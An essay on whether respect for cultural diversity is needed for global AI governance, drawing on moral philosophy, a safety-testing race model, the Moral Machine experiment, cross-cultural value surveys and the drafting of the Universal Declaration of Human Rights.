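# Cultural diversity and global cooperation in the governance of advanced AI

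## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as today's best, including possible systems that would exceed human ability in most fields. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the leading systems, and people in nearly every country use them. Since the late 2010s, governments, companies and international bodies have tried to agree on how AI should be built and used. Much of what they have produced is statements of principle. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) cites an inventory of 160 of them.

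Many proposals for further global cooperation rest on two claims. The diversity claim is that countries will reject or break rules for advanced AI unless the rules respect cultural diversity. The cooperation claim is that no country can manage the risks alone, because the harms cross borders and competition rewards whoever takes fewer precautions. Calls for inclusive global governance often treat the two as one claim, but either could be true without the other.

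### Preconditions of what?

The diversity claim is about acceptance. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, gives the usual reason for it, which is that non-Western governments may regard existing guidelines as colonialism by other means and may then block the enforcement of global rules. But agreement does not always require this kind of acceptance. Governments sign texts that fit poorly with their own traditions when they want a market, a loan or an ally, and a powerful country can collect signatures that way. It is less clear what those signatures are worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised 2026) raises the same doubt about bargains within a society, where it may be prudent for weaker members to accept terms from stronger ones, but it is not obvious that the terms then have moral authority over them.

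Respect for diversity is therefore more plausible as a condition for a fair agreement, and that claim is nearly true by definition. Whether a lasting agreement also requires it is an empirical question. If it does, we would expect states to reinterpret, ignore or withdraw from rules that disregard their values once they can do so without serious harm to their interests.

The cooperation claim is about safety. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, warn that competition between states or commercial ecosystems may lead to too little investment in safety. A toy model shows when this happens. Suppose two countries, A and B, each have a company about to release a more capable AI model, and each must decide whether to insist on further safety testing. Let *g* be the advantage a country gains, and its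 rival loses, if it alone skips the tests. Let *d* be the expected damage that one country's skipped tests do to each of the two. The outcomes, for A and then B, are:

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 0, 0 | −*g* − *d*, *g* − *d* |
| A skips | *g* − *d*, −*g* − *d* | −2*d*, −2*d* |

If *g* is larger than *d*, each country does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, and both end up at −2*d* when they could have had 0 if both had tested. If *d* is larger than *g*, each country tests in its own interest, without a treaty. The cooperation claim depends on how governments weigh the gain from being first against the damage they would do to themselves. A government that fears its own systems more than its rival's lead might slow down on its own, though it would still be exposed to a rival that judged the danger differently.

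The claim also applies to fewer areas than its supporters sometimes suggest. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues expect regional standards to be suitable, perhaps necessary, in fields such as healthcare, where cultures may weigh the trade-offs differently. They see a need for international agreement on automated targeting, military systems that act faster than people can judge, and systems that one region develops and another uses. In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, an essay about their paper, Gabbott goes further and argues that AI is too far-reaching for any nation-by-nation governance. That seems right for only some risks.

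Only states that can build or host dangerous systems are caught in the testing trap, and at the frontier there are few of them. An agreement among those states could reduce the danger, and it would have to bridge perhaps two or three political traditions, far fewer than an agreement among all United Nations members. Gabbott objects that stopping there would be unfair, because poorer countries are likely to bear many of AI's harms, from badly paid data-labelling work to the extraction of their citizens' data, and so have a claim to a say.

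### Three views of morality

Whether respect for diversity is compatible with common rules depends partly on what moral disagreement is. A good test case is whether a government may read the personal data that companies hold on its citizens. According to Fung and Etienne, European guidelines protect personal data against both companies and the state, while Chinese guidelines restrict companies and other potential abusers but leave the state with full access.

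Universalism is the view that some moral standards hold for everyone, whatever their culture. A universalist about privacy thinks the same standards of privacy hold in Shanghai and Paris, so if the two cities disagree about them, at least one is wrong, though universalism alone does not determine which.

Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture or standpoint. "The government should not read this data" could then be true relative to European standards and false relative to Chinese ones, with neither side mistaken. Evidence that cultures disagree does not establish moral relativism because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, reasonable and well-informed people might still be able to resolve the disagreements.

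Value pluralism is the view that there are several genuine values, which can conflict and have no single correct ranking. For a pluralist, privacy, public safety and social harmony are all real goods. A society that gives its police access to people's data gives up some privacy for more safety or harmony, and a society that denies them access makes the opposite trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) says that people can choose rightly and still reasonably regret what they gave up. This fits pluralism, but would be odd if every value were an amount of the same thing. The entry also says that pluralism does not entail relativism. A pluralist can condemn a government that reads private messages to blackmail its critics, since that serves none of these values.

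Relativism is a poor foundation for mutual respect between cultures, though some defenders of cultural diversity appeal to it. In 1947, while the United Nations debated human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that no one can show one culture's values to be better than another's. But "societies ought to tolerate each other's practices" is itself a moral claim, so a consistent relativist must accept that it applies only to societies whose own standards include it. Most philosophers, the encyclopedia reports, reject the step from relativism to tolerance. Pluralism gives a better reason to listen to other traditions, because a tradition that ranks values differently may preserve something that one's own sacrifices.

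### Three ways to sign the same rule

Suppose a European government and the Chinese government both sign a rule that no company may train an AI model on people's personal data without their consent. They could have very different reasons for signing it.

One kind of agreement is what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles, each for their own moral reasons. A European government might support a privacy rule because it believes individuals have a right to control what others know about them. The Chinese government might support the same rule because it believes, in the Confucian tradition that Fung and Etienne describe, that good rulers protect their people and that companies owe the community self-discipline. Both would consider the rule morally right. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues take their main example from the philosopher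 Charles Taylor, who argued that Buddhism and Western philosophy give the human agent very different places in the cosmos but still seem to support the same human rights norms. The best-known attempt to reach such an agreement is the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights between 1946 and 1948.

A modus vivendi is an arrangement that each side keeps only because of its own interests and the present balance of power. Here each government might keep the rule because it fears that the other country's companies will harvest its citizens' data, and because it wants its own companies to sell in the other's market. Coeckelbergh describes something close to this as a fallback for a world of nationalism and war. Thomas Hobbes argued that people accept government to escape a state of constant conflict, and Coeckelbergh's version is that countries could accept a minimal AI contract to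 survive, without any moral convergence. Such an arrangement is weak because the reasons for keeping it can disappear. If one country's companies no longer needed the foreign market, its government would lose a motive for keeping the rule.

The remaining route is what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement, in which the parties agree on a rule or outcome and leave its justification open. The delegates agree that companies must stop training on data without consent, and they drop the preamble they couldn't agree on. Some delegates have moral reasons for supporting the rule, others have commercial ones, and a few may never have worked out their reasons.

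An outsider cannot tell from the signed text which of these has happened. The differences appear when circumstances change. A shift in power threatens a modus vivendi most and an overlapping consensus least, while a new kind of case strains all of them. For example, if the police ask a company for data it collected with consent, the request is wrong under the European reason for the rule but permissible under the Chinese reason, at least as Fung and Etienne give it. The two sides would disagree even if both held the rule out of moral conviction, because their convictions lead them to apply it differently to new cases.

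Wong, a philosopher whose objection ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues discuss, argues that norms which many cultures can justify in their own ways risk becoming so "thin" that they lose all moral content. Søraker, another writer on information ethics, acknowledges the related worry that such agreements may be fragile. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues adopt his reply that a norm with several independent justifications should be more stable than a norm with one. This reply addresses fragility better than thinness. A principle such as "respect privacy" attracts support from everywhere partly because it commits nobody to anything in particular. A rule about consent and training data is worth having because it commits people to something specific, but that also makes it harder to agree to.

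### How much of the conflict is misunderstanding?

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, who worked in Cambridge and Beijing, make the most developed case for optimism. Their comparison of East Asia with Europe and North America starts with mistrust, which they count among the biggest barriers to cooperation. They trace the mistrust between the United States and China partly to political tension and partly to a belief that "Eastern" and "Western" values differ irreconcilably on issues such as privacy. They spend much of the paper arguing against that belief.

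Misunderstandings between China and the West start with errors of fact. China's social credit system is a web of separate platforms, with most scores given by financial institutions, according to scholars cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, but Western commentators have often described it as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. China's Ministry of Public Security investigated 683 apps in 2019 and banned 100 that November for failing to meet privacy standards, yet many Westerners suppose that China does not regulate data privacy. Widely reported American figures for Chinese public spending on AI research may be wrong by a factor of ten. Chinese observers tend to treat the United States as the whole of the West and overlook how much European privacy law differs from American. Knowledge is uneven because Chinese researchers usually read English, while few of their Western counterparts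 read Chinese.

Gabbott adds an example of a translation that had consequences. Western commentators read China's 2017 AI plan as a bid for domination, partly because an English version had China becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Eric Schmidt, formerly executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a summit that year that the Chinese government had said it would dominate the industry. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, later wrote that the plan meant *a* global centre, not the only one. She had her own reasons to prefer the gentler reading, but the plan's wording was ambiguous, and Schmidt's version presented only one reading.

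ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements will remain once the errors are corrected, for instance over the relation between the individual, society and the state, but they deny that these must block cooperation. They argue that countries need common rules only in some areas, where they can agree on practice while differing on principle, through overlapping consensus or an incompletely theorized agreement. They suggest that finding norms that several value systems support may matter much more than reaching a global consensus on fundamental values. They recommend translating key documents, exchanging researchers, and running joint research on where agreement is necessary.

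The paper makes a persuasive case that misunderstanding is common, but a weaker one that it does more damage than differences in values. The evidence consists of examples and insights from a July 2019 workshop whose members already took part in joint projects between the regions, and nobody measured how much mistrust would remain if the misunderstandings were cleared up. One of the paper's precedents also counts against its argument. It cites the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that countries can agree without sharing an ethical theory, but no state that has nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, and a dispute about ethical theory was hardly what kept those states out.

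Some misunderstandings also benefit the people who repeat them, and exchange programmes will do little to correct these. ÓhÉigeartaigh himself told Gabbott that if there is a race, it is between American technology companies, and that he worries about firms using the need to stay ahead of China to justify moving too fast.

### The sceptical reply

Fung and Etienne start from the same overlap between documents but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They compare eight Chinese principles for AI with seven European requirements and find that similar words have different content. Under fairness, the European text protects specific groups, such as those defined by gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese text refers to upgrading all industries and reducing regional disparities. The European document requires transparency, while the Chinese one calls for continuous improvement in it.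 They argue that ethics "by nature, is not consensual", and that people with different moral doctrines often disagree even about which questions to ask. Noema's *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* makes the broader claim that different beliefs about the nature of being still shape what societies value, and contrasts Silicon Valley's idea of the sovereign individual with China's idea of a person embedded in a collective.

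Molotokienė (2026) states this scepticism most strongly in *Intercultural Artificial Intelligence*. She writes in the abstract that cultures do not agree on common guidelines because the guidelines rest on distinct worldviews and there is no universally accepted and reliable method for resolving disagreements about values. Philosophers know the underlying argument from debates about relativism. Two moral frameworks may share too few concepts and standards to settle their differences, and there may be no impartial standpoint from which any reasonable person could judge between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records several replies. Alasdair MacIntyre held that people can sometimes use imagination to see that a rival tradition is rationally superior to their own. Followers of Kant and of Aristotle argue that reason or human nature favours one framework over the rest. Relativists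 answer that these theories are as disputed as the moral questions they are meant to settle.

Even if the sceptics are right that no neutral method exists, governments may still be able to agree on a rule, because none of the three kinds of agreement requires such a method. Molotokienė herself defends a universalism that allows for plural interpretations. The lack of a neutral method matters when the parties must apply the rule to a case its drafters did not foresee. Courts do this within a country, but two countries may have no body whose interpretation both accept, so they can come to interpret the same rule differently.

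The sceptics' explanation of these differences is also open to doubt. Fung and Etienne say that Chinese people accept state access to data because of a Confucian habit of trusting the heads of family and state. But they also observe that people in Japan, which has a similar Buddhist and Confucian culture, trust their government less than people in many European countries do, and they point to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident as a reason. If one accident can reduce trust that much, recent experience of government matters more, relative to inherited culture, than their comparison implies.

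### Values, interests and trust

The dispute over state access to data shows how hard it is to tell what a disagreement is about. Fung and Etienne treat the Chinese position as a moral outlook that citizens share. But state access is equally a power that any government would be reluctant to give up, and European officials might well want it too if their courts and voters allowed it. Asking what would end the dispute helps separate these possibilities.

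A disagreement is about values if it would remain even when both sides gained equally from a rule and were certain that the other would comply. It is about interests if a better share of the benefits would settle it. It is about trust if both sides want the rule but hold back because each expects the other to cheat. The remedy is then verification, which means checking by inspection, measurement or reporting that a party keeps its commitments. The testing trap involves interests and trust but no difference in values, since two countries with identical moral traditions could fall into it. Coeckelbergh, writing five years after ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, judges that the main obstacles to global governance now seem to be geopolitical. If he is right, a text that respects every culture may still fail for geopolitical reasons.

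*Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence*, a conference poster, distinguishes conflicts of preference, conflicts over facts and moral conflicts. The first usually call for a fair compromise, the second call for finding out the truth, and moral conflicts might call for either. Negotiators who mistake one kind for another choose the wrong remedy, such as offering concessions to a government that is misinformed or sending experts to one that understands the proposal but dislikes it. Some proposals try to avoid moral conflict by starting from a goal that people are supposed to share whatever their ideology, such as human survival. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues similarly suggest that avoiding threats to safety and security may be the easier place to begin.

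When parties' values do differ, they can disagree at different levels. Stated principles are the most visible level and the easiest to agree on. China and the European Union both endorse privacy, but only the European Union interprets it to include protecting data from the state. Dignity is also open to conflicting interpretations. Coeckelbergh cites work by Rueda and colleagues showing that people have invoked it both for and against care robots for the elderly.

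Cultural diversity also matters at the level of an AI model's behaviour. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims or follow the values intended for it, and someone has to choose them. If a user asks a chatbot to compile a file on a neighbour, or asks whether the police should be able to read private messages, the reply depends on the model's training text, the people who rated its answers and the developer's instructions. Two governments could agree on a principle of privacy, and even on its meaning, while their citizens use models that give opposite advice. Pluralistic alignment tries to deal with this diversity by designing AI systems to represent or serve several value systems instead of one. The dispute then shifts to who decides what range of values a model should serve.

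## The Moral Machine experiment and other measurements of how values differ

One way to choose the values an AI system follows is to ask the people who will live with it. In June 2016, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities opened the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes had failed and it could not save everyone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues put the number of participants at over 2.3 million.

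"The Moral Machine experiment" justified its survey by applying the diversity claim to consumers. Ethicists might agree on how a car should behave in such a crash, but their work would be useless if the public disliked the answer and refused to buy the cars.

### How the experiment worked

In each session, a visitor judged 13 accidents. The car could either stay on course and kill one group of characters or swerve and kill another, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that included babies in pushchairs, pregnant women, doctors, executives, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats.

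One accident in each session was entirely random. The other twelve tested six features of the characters (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status), with two accidents for each feature. The software also varied at random which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. That made nine factors and about 26 million possible accidents, too many for an ordinary survey, so the researchers wanted a game that would spread online.

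Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect for each factor. This is the probability that participants spared characters with a given feature, minus the probability that they spared characters with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else that varied. Suppose that 1,000 accidents set a younger group against an older one. The younger group crosses legally in 500 of them, and participants spare it 410 times. It crosses against the light in the other 500, and participants spare it 335 times. Participants therefore spare the young in 745 accidents and the old in 255, so the effect of age is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49. The study did find an effect of 0.49 for age, but the split by legality is invented.

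An effect of 0 would mean that age made no difference, and an effect of 1 would mean that participants always spared the young. The effect does not measure how many people share the preference. It would also be 0.49 if 49 of every 100 participants always spared the young and the other 51 chose at random.

### What participants preferred

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues suggest that discussions of a universal machine ethics could start from these preferences. Nearly half a million participants answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed a preference. For example, men and women both tended to spare women, but the tendency was stronger among women.

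The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 participants by how similar their preferences were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French influence. The table lists the nine preferences from strongest to weakest, following the order in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, a later paper that discusses public attitudes to self-driving cars.

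| Factor | Worldwide preference | How the clusters differ |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | Much weaker in the Southern cluster |
| Number | More lives over fewer | Strongest in the Western cluster |
| Age | Young over old | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
| Law | Legal crossers over jaywalkers | Little difference |
| Status | Higher over lower | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
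| Fitness | Fit over less fit | Strong in the Southern cluster |
| Gender | Women over men | Strong in the Southern cluster |
| Position | Pedestrians over passengers | Little difference |
| Action | Staying on course over swerving | Some difference |

It is easy to read too much into the clusters. Before grouping the countries, the researchers rescaled the nine factors to count equally, so a disagreement about swerving, where preferences were weak everywhere, mattered as much as one about saving more lives. "Weaker" in the table means weaker than in other countries, so a preference labelled "weaker" can still be strong. Clustering software will also sort almost any set of countries into groups. Stronger evidence that these groups are meaningful is that they roughly match a map of world cultures that other researchers had already drawn from different data.

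*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Preferences followed the same pattern in every country, but their strength varied substantially.

The differences in the Moral Machine data also correlate with other differences between the countries. The further a country's culture was from that of the United States, as measured using the World Values Survey, the more its participants' choices differed from those of Americans. The rank correlation across 72 countries was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. Participants from individualistic countries put more weight on saving the larger number. Those from collectivistic countries, where people emphasise respect for elders, favoured the young less. Participants favoured high-status characters more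 in countries with more economic inequality, and female characters more in countries where women had better prospects of health and survival.

Participants from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were harsher on jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues presume that people elsewhere see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it, and so tolerate it more. If they are right, part of the apparent difference between moral traditions comes from people's experience of government and could change as institutions change. Correlations can't show whether this explanation is correct, because wealth, individualism and good governance often occur in the same countries.

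Germany had already issued guidelines for self-driving cars in such situations, which Awad and colleagues describe as the first official ones. In 2017 a government commission put human life above animal life, as the participants did, and left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. It prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the participants' preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the data. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers need not follow public opinion on this, but they predict a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

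### The self-selected sample and the missing third option

The participants were self-selected, and they had to be online and interested enough to play. Awad and colleagues concede that the sample may not match any country's population and that policymakers should not treat the results as conclusive. In defence of the sample, they note that the results fit known cultural groupings and economic statistics, that they checked the results by reweighting the sample, and that internet users interested in technology are likely to be the first buyers of self-driving cars. This defence is reasonable for a car maker but weaker for anyone asking how far whole populations agree, since players from different countries may be more alike than the populations they come from.

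Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, made the more damaging criticism that the Moral Machine forced people to choose between, say, a man and a woman, so nobody could say that the car should ignore gender. They gave 2,352 people in the United States and Britain a simplified version of the questions. Some participants had to choose as in the original, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. The others had a third option, to treat the lives of both kinds of people equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those with the third option chose equal treatment. About 80% also wanted equal treatment for children and the elderly.

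Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine website had included race. Adding up the forced choices might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean people want cars to discriminate by race.

In a reply published alongside the criticism, the Moral Machine's researchers point out that the first two options in Bigman and Gray's survey contained the word "kill" and the third did not. They suggest that the third could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had already tested a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features, on another 843 Americans. Large majorities still chose this option for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But on half of the questions, support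 for equality was between 16 and 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording, and 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

The researchers also had unpublished data from 585,531 participants who, after finishing a session, used sliders to say how much each factor should matter. Their answers mostly matched the original results. Participants still favoured humans, larger numbers, the young and legal crossers. Where the original preferences had been weak, the most common slider position was the middle, which meant indifference. This was the case for gender, fitness, whether the characters were pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car had to swerve. The results clearly differed only for social status, as participants had favoured high-status characters in the accidents but said on the sliders that status should not count.

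This is a good reply, but the sliders were not a neutral test, because they started at positions estimated from each person's earlier choices and people tend to stay near a starting point. It therefore remains unclear whether people want cars to consider age, since most people in one format wanted cars to ignore it and most in the other wanted cars to favour the young. The Moral Machine's researchers say that people may have no settled preference for either method to discover. Bigman and Gray's samples also came from two Western countries, so we cannot tell from them whether people elsewhere would choose the third option as often.

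In a later paper, Paulo and Bigman argue that people can understand equal treatment in different ways, and they propose the concept of impartiality instead. For example, equal treatment could mean giving every person the same chance of survival, so that a car tosses a coin to decide between saving one pedestrian and saving five. It could also mean giving every life the same weight, so that the car always saves the five.

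Outcomes will also rarely be certain for real cars, whereas participants on the website knew exactly who everyone was and who would die. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of the debate about these dilemmas, reports research in which people wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not this produced the best result. Car makers in every country could probably adopt that rule without deciding how to weigh a child's life against a pensioner's.

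### Rules that 60 societies share

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested their theory that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of cooperation that all human groups face. The theory opposes the view in the American Anthropological Association's 1947 declaration, which treated morality as varying from people to people. They used game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each person's best choice depends on what others do, to derive seven kinds of behaviour that they predicted people everywhere would consider good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property.

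They looked for these seven behaviours in an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions and to limit how many had copied their customs from each other. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources, and recorded whether each paragraph described any of the behaviours as morally good or bad. This gave 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour was considered good. The exception was among the Chuuk, a Pacific people, for whom stealing openly could be admirable because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good.

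The result of 961 out of 962 is narrower than it sounds, because the average society had evidence for only 4.4 of the seven rules. Respect for property appeared in 54 societies and helping family in 47, but fair division of disputed resources appeared in only nine. Some gaps probably exist because anthropologists never wrote about the subject, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also had evidence for more of the rules. The coding was also generous, because a mere mention of "property rights" counted as approval. Two of the researchers did the first round of coding. When an independent coder repeated the work without knowing the hypothesis, agreement was moderate overall and poor for fairness, but the coders never disagreed about whether people considered a rule good or bad, only about whether it was present.

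The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment printed with the article, objected that people also moralise things that have little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead, and wondered what evidence would count against the theory. His points challenge the claim that cooperation explains all of morality more than the finding that these seven rules are widespread. Curry and colleagues conclude that their data do not support extreme forms of moral relativism. That is fair if relativism means that societies share no values. But universal agreement would not refute relativism about moral truth, any more than disagreement proves it, because a relativist can accept that everyone shares a view and still deny that this makes it true for all cultures.

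The content of the shared rules can help or hinder global cooperation. Under the coding instructions, helping the group included siding with it in a dispute, favouring its members and going to war to defend it. Respect for property meant not stealing "from your group at least". Two countries could both refuse to give up an advantage in AI to a foreign rival because they follow these rules.

### Values that have moved apart

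The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to test whether the countries' values have become more alike. They took 40 questions that appeared in all seven rounds of the survey, put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged them for each country. For each question, they then calculated the standard deviation of the country averages, a measure of spread that grows as countries diverge.

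They found divergence on 27 of the 40 values, with the greatest on questions about tolerance and individual freedom versus obedience. Between the first round and the last, the spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. The share of Australians who named obedience fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in its latest, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%.

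Countries did not usually move in opposite directions like this. On the most divergent questions, average views in Asia and Africa stayed roughly stable while Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive. A theory popular among social scientists had predicted that other countries would also become more permissive as they grew rich. Income per person in both Hong Kong and Canada rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

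Few countries took part in the earliest rounds, so changes in which countries took part might have produced the trend. Jackson and Medvedev checked this with 33 countries that had data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, and found that their values had also diverged since the 1990s. They found no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s, and further tests suggested that divergence had gradually slowed. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries became more alike. The association between geographical closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh, where 0 means no association.

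This pattern makes regional agreement on AI look easier than global agreement, at least where rules depend on attitudes to personal freedom. The survey's most divergent topics may not bear directly on AI safety, since people who disagree about divorce may well agree that an AI company should test its models. The indirect effect could be larger, because politicians can use a dispute over values to rally support. Jackson and Medvedev mention that Russia has framed its war in Ukraine as a war against Western values, but say they do not know how far governments deliberately cultivate such differences.

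### How both findings can be true

Curry and colleagues asked whether people consider something good. Jackson and Medvedev used many questions that involve a conflict between two goods, such as a person's freedom to leave a marriage and the duty to keep a family together. Societies can agree that both matter and still disagree about which should take priority.

Two societies could both value saving more lives and saving the young, as nearly all participants' countries in the Moral Machine experiment seem to, and still want a car to make opposite choices. Suppose the car must hit either one child or three old people. Let *n* be the value a society puts on saving one more life, and *y* the extra value it puts on saving a child instead of an old person. Saving the old people saves two more lives, so the society will want the car to save them if 2*n* is larger than *y*, and to save the child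 if *y* is larger than 2*n*.

Curry and colleagues could not measure such rankings because they recorded only whether people approved of a behaviour. The reports gave them the impression that the rankings vary. Some societies put family before the group while others did the reverse, and a duty of revenge could override group solidarity or yield to it. Besides the Chuuk thief, they noted 18 cases in which two of the seven rules conflicted, half of them involving a conflict between family and group.

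A value pluralist would expect this. It is also another reason why AI principles are easier to agree on than specific rules, since principles can be listed without being ranked.

### Disagreement inside countries

A national average can make a country look more united than it is. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis named obedience. If we pool equal numbers from each country, the share naming it is 33.5%, and the total variance is 0.335 × 0.665, or about 0.223. The variance between the countries is the square of half the gap between their shares, 0.155², or about 0.024. So about 11% of the variation lies between the countries and 89% among people within them. By the same calculation, only about half of one per cent of the variation in the first surveys lies between the countries.

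So even on a value that has diverged sharply, disagreement within each of these two countries is much larger than the difference between them. The national difference can still do harm because a government negotiates as one party, and a gap of 31 percentage points can decide its position even though millions of its citizens would side with the other country.

Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement within countries is rising in some and falling in others, with no general trend. They also found that countries whose citizens agree more with one another tend to differ more from the rest of the world. Sweden and Norway have formed a consensus around permissive values, and China and Ghana around different ones. The average views of divided countries, such as India and South Africa, are closer to those found elsewhere.

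These projects did not measure what people fear from advanced AI or what they want their governments to regulate. The Moral Machine covered only self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes, and the other two projects covered morality and social values in general. People's attitudes to obedience or jaywalking in a given country are a poor guide to whether they worry more about losing their jobs to AI or about missing its benefits.

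## The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 1946 to 1948

Governments that want common rules have to agree on wording, even where surveys show that people's values differ. Governments from different moral traditions did this with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 1946 the United Nations set up a Commission on Human Rights, chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, the widow of President Franklin D. Roosevelt. The General Assembly adopted the commission's text, much amended, on 10 December 1948. Donnelly (2021) calls the declaration the first major document to set out international human rights in full and with authority.

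### The drafters

The commission assigned the drafting to a smaller committee, which first met in June 1947. The United Nations' *Report of the Drafting Committee to the Commission on Human Rights* (1947) lists delegates from Australia, Chile, China, France, Lebanon, the Soviet Union and Britain. Roosevelt represented the United States.

Two of the delegates, P. C. Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon, were philosophers by training or inclination. Roth (2023), in *P.C. Chang and Charles Malik*, treats them as the Declaration's two philosophers. Chang was a playwright and educator who drew on Confucian thought. Malik was a Christian who believed in natural law, the doctrine that moral principles follow from human nature and that reason can discover them. According to Roth's *PC Chang and the Quest for a Global Ethic*, John Humphrey, the Canadian law professor who served as the commission's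 secretary, called Chang a "master of compromise". Chang and Malik both had doctorates from American universities, so they had more in common with each other, and with Roosevelt, than their nationalities suggest.

In the autumn of 1948 the draft went to the Assembly's Third Committee, where every member state had a seat and Malik presided. By the United Nations library's count, the committee spent 81 meetings on it and considered 168 amendments.

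### Article 1

Most delegates regarded the first article as the Declaration's credo, according to Columbia University's *Article 1*, a history of its drafting. The article reads: "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights ..."

The word "reason" entered the draft before "conscience". *Charles Malik, His Idea of 'Reason'* (Pallares-Yabur, 2022) connects its introduction with Malik, in whose philosophy reason had an obvious place. Chang thought reason alone was too narrow a description of a human being. In June 1947 he asked the drafting committee to add the Confucian idea of *ren*, for which the drafters used the word "conscience". Chang himself translated *ren* literally as "two-man-mindedness" and more freely as sympathy, or awareness of one's fellow human beings.

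"Conscience" was a poor translation of *ren*. For most European readers, conscience is an individual's private sense of right and wrong, whereas *ren* concerns how people relate to each other. The drafters had included a Confucian idea, but a Confucian might not recognise it in the translation, and a European would not notice that it came from another tradition.

The change from "All men" to "All human beings" has at least three explanations. Columbia University credits the Commission on the Status of Women, under Bodil Begtrup of Denmark, and adds that Roosevelt doubted the change was needed, because people already understood "mankind" to include women. Malay Mail (2023) credits Hansa Mehta, an Indian women's rights campaigner. *Article by Article*, a book on the Declaration, attributes the final wording to a mistake in passing on the text after Belgium proposed the change.

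The draft that reached the Third Committee described people as endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience. Some delegates took this to mean only that reason and conscience are essential to being human. Others took it as a theory that rights come from nature, which raised the question of who or what had made nature. To answer that question, Brazil proposed that the sentence begin "Created in the image and likeness of God", according to the United Nations' *Recapitulation of amendments to article 1 of the draft Declaration* (1948). Chang's delegation instead asked the committee to delete both "by nature" and "born", in the United Nations' *China* (1948).

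*The Origin of Human Rights*, a student history of the debate from National History Day, recounts Chang's argument that believers could still find God in a text that did not mention him. In reply to Brazil, another delegate asked the committee not to put obstacles in the way of countries that might otherwise support the text. Brazil withdrew its amendment but reserved the right to raise the matter again. The committee then accepted a Belgian proposal to delete "by nature", with four votes against and nine abstentions. Sources differ on the number of votes in favour, with Columbia University giving 29 and National History Day giving 26.

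Chang wanted to go further and remove the whole clause about reason and conscience, including the word added at his urging the year before. Malik, a Christian philosopher, objected that the article should state what distinguishes human beings from animals. Alexei Pavlov, the delegate of the officially atheist Soviet Union, helped him keep the clause by pointing out that the committee could retain the two attributes without saying where they came from.

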